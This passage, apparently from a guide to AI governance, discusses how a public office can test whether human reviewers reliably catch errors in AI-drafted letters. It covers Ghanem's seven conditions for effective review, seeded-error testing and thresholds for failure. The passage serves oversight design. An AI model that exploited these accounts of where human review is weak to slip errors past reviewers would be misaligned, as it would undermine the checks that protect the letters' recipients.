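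*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a longer record that runs from the source data through the decision to its effects and any feedback, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. After a successful appeal, such a record would help the office find the step where the error began, but the office would also have to store more personal data.

Ghanem sets out seven conditions for effective review in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, each with indicators to watch.

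| Condition | Requirement | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and practises regularly | Unaided catch rate on seeded errors |
| Time | The reviewer has more time than a competent check needs | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | The evidence, its origin and the model's uncertainty are available | Missing fields in decision records |
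| Judgement first | The reviewer records a view before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record; disagreement rate |
| Vigilance | The reviewer meets seeded errors and varying reliability | Seeded catch rate over time; override rate against measured error rate |
| Organisational independence | The reviewer is outside the team that builds or runs the model | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
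| Power to halt | A tested way to stop the system exists | Time taken to halt it in drills |

Only the indicators for competence and vigilance measure whether reviewers find errors. An office could do well on the other five and still miss two thirds of the errors. Ghanem bases the list on earlier research and reports no new experiment, so nobody yet knows how well the indicators work together.

Seeded errors can also help explain a poor result. Suppose the office gave its reviewers another set of 50 seeded letters, with 20 minutes for each. If they caught 45 of the errors, they probably have too little time in the ordinary queue. If they caught only 20, the office should look at their training and at whether the files contain what reviewers need.

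### When to stop relying on the step

The office should decide what counts as failure before the test, because it will be tempted to lower the standard after a bad result. Suppose it will accept faults in at most 0.85% of letters, the threshold used earlier. If 3% of drafts are faulty, reviewers must catch at least 72% of the faults. If they catch 29 or fewer of 50 seeded errors, the whole 95% interval lies below 72% and the step fails, so catching 17 is a clear failure. If they catch 43 or more, the whole interval lies above 72%. For any result in between, the office needs to seed more errors.

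These cut-offs are based on an error rate of exactly 3%. If the true rate were 5%, reviewers would have to catch 83% of the faults. Seeded errors also tend to be easier to catch than real ones, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. A pass applies only to the system and working conditions the office tested.

The office should also stop relying on review if reviewers refuse sound letters as often as faulty ones. It should likewise stop relying on a reviewer who never overrides a system known to make errors. In Ghanem's view, such a person is not reviewing, "whatever the process document says".

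The office shouldn't just remove the reviewers after a failed test, because they still stop about ten faulty letters a day. But the office can no longer rely on their approval to show that its drafting chain is safe to use. Until a new test gives a better result, it needs to reduce the error rate, add other checks or let the chain draft fewer kinds of letter.

For some letters, audits may also work better than individual approvals. Ghanem predicts that when volume is high, auditing a sample of low-risk, reversible actions will catch more errors than having people approve each one, but he says this hypothesis still needs testing. The office could test it by planting the same errors in routine letters under both arrangements and comparing how many its staff find, and how soon.
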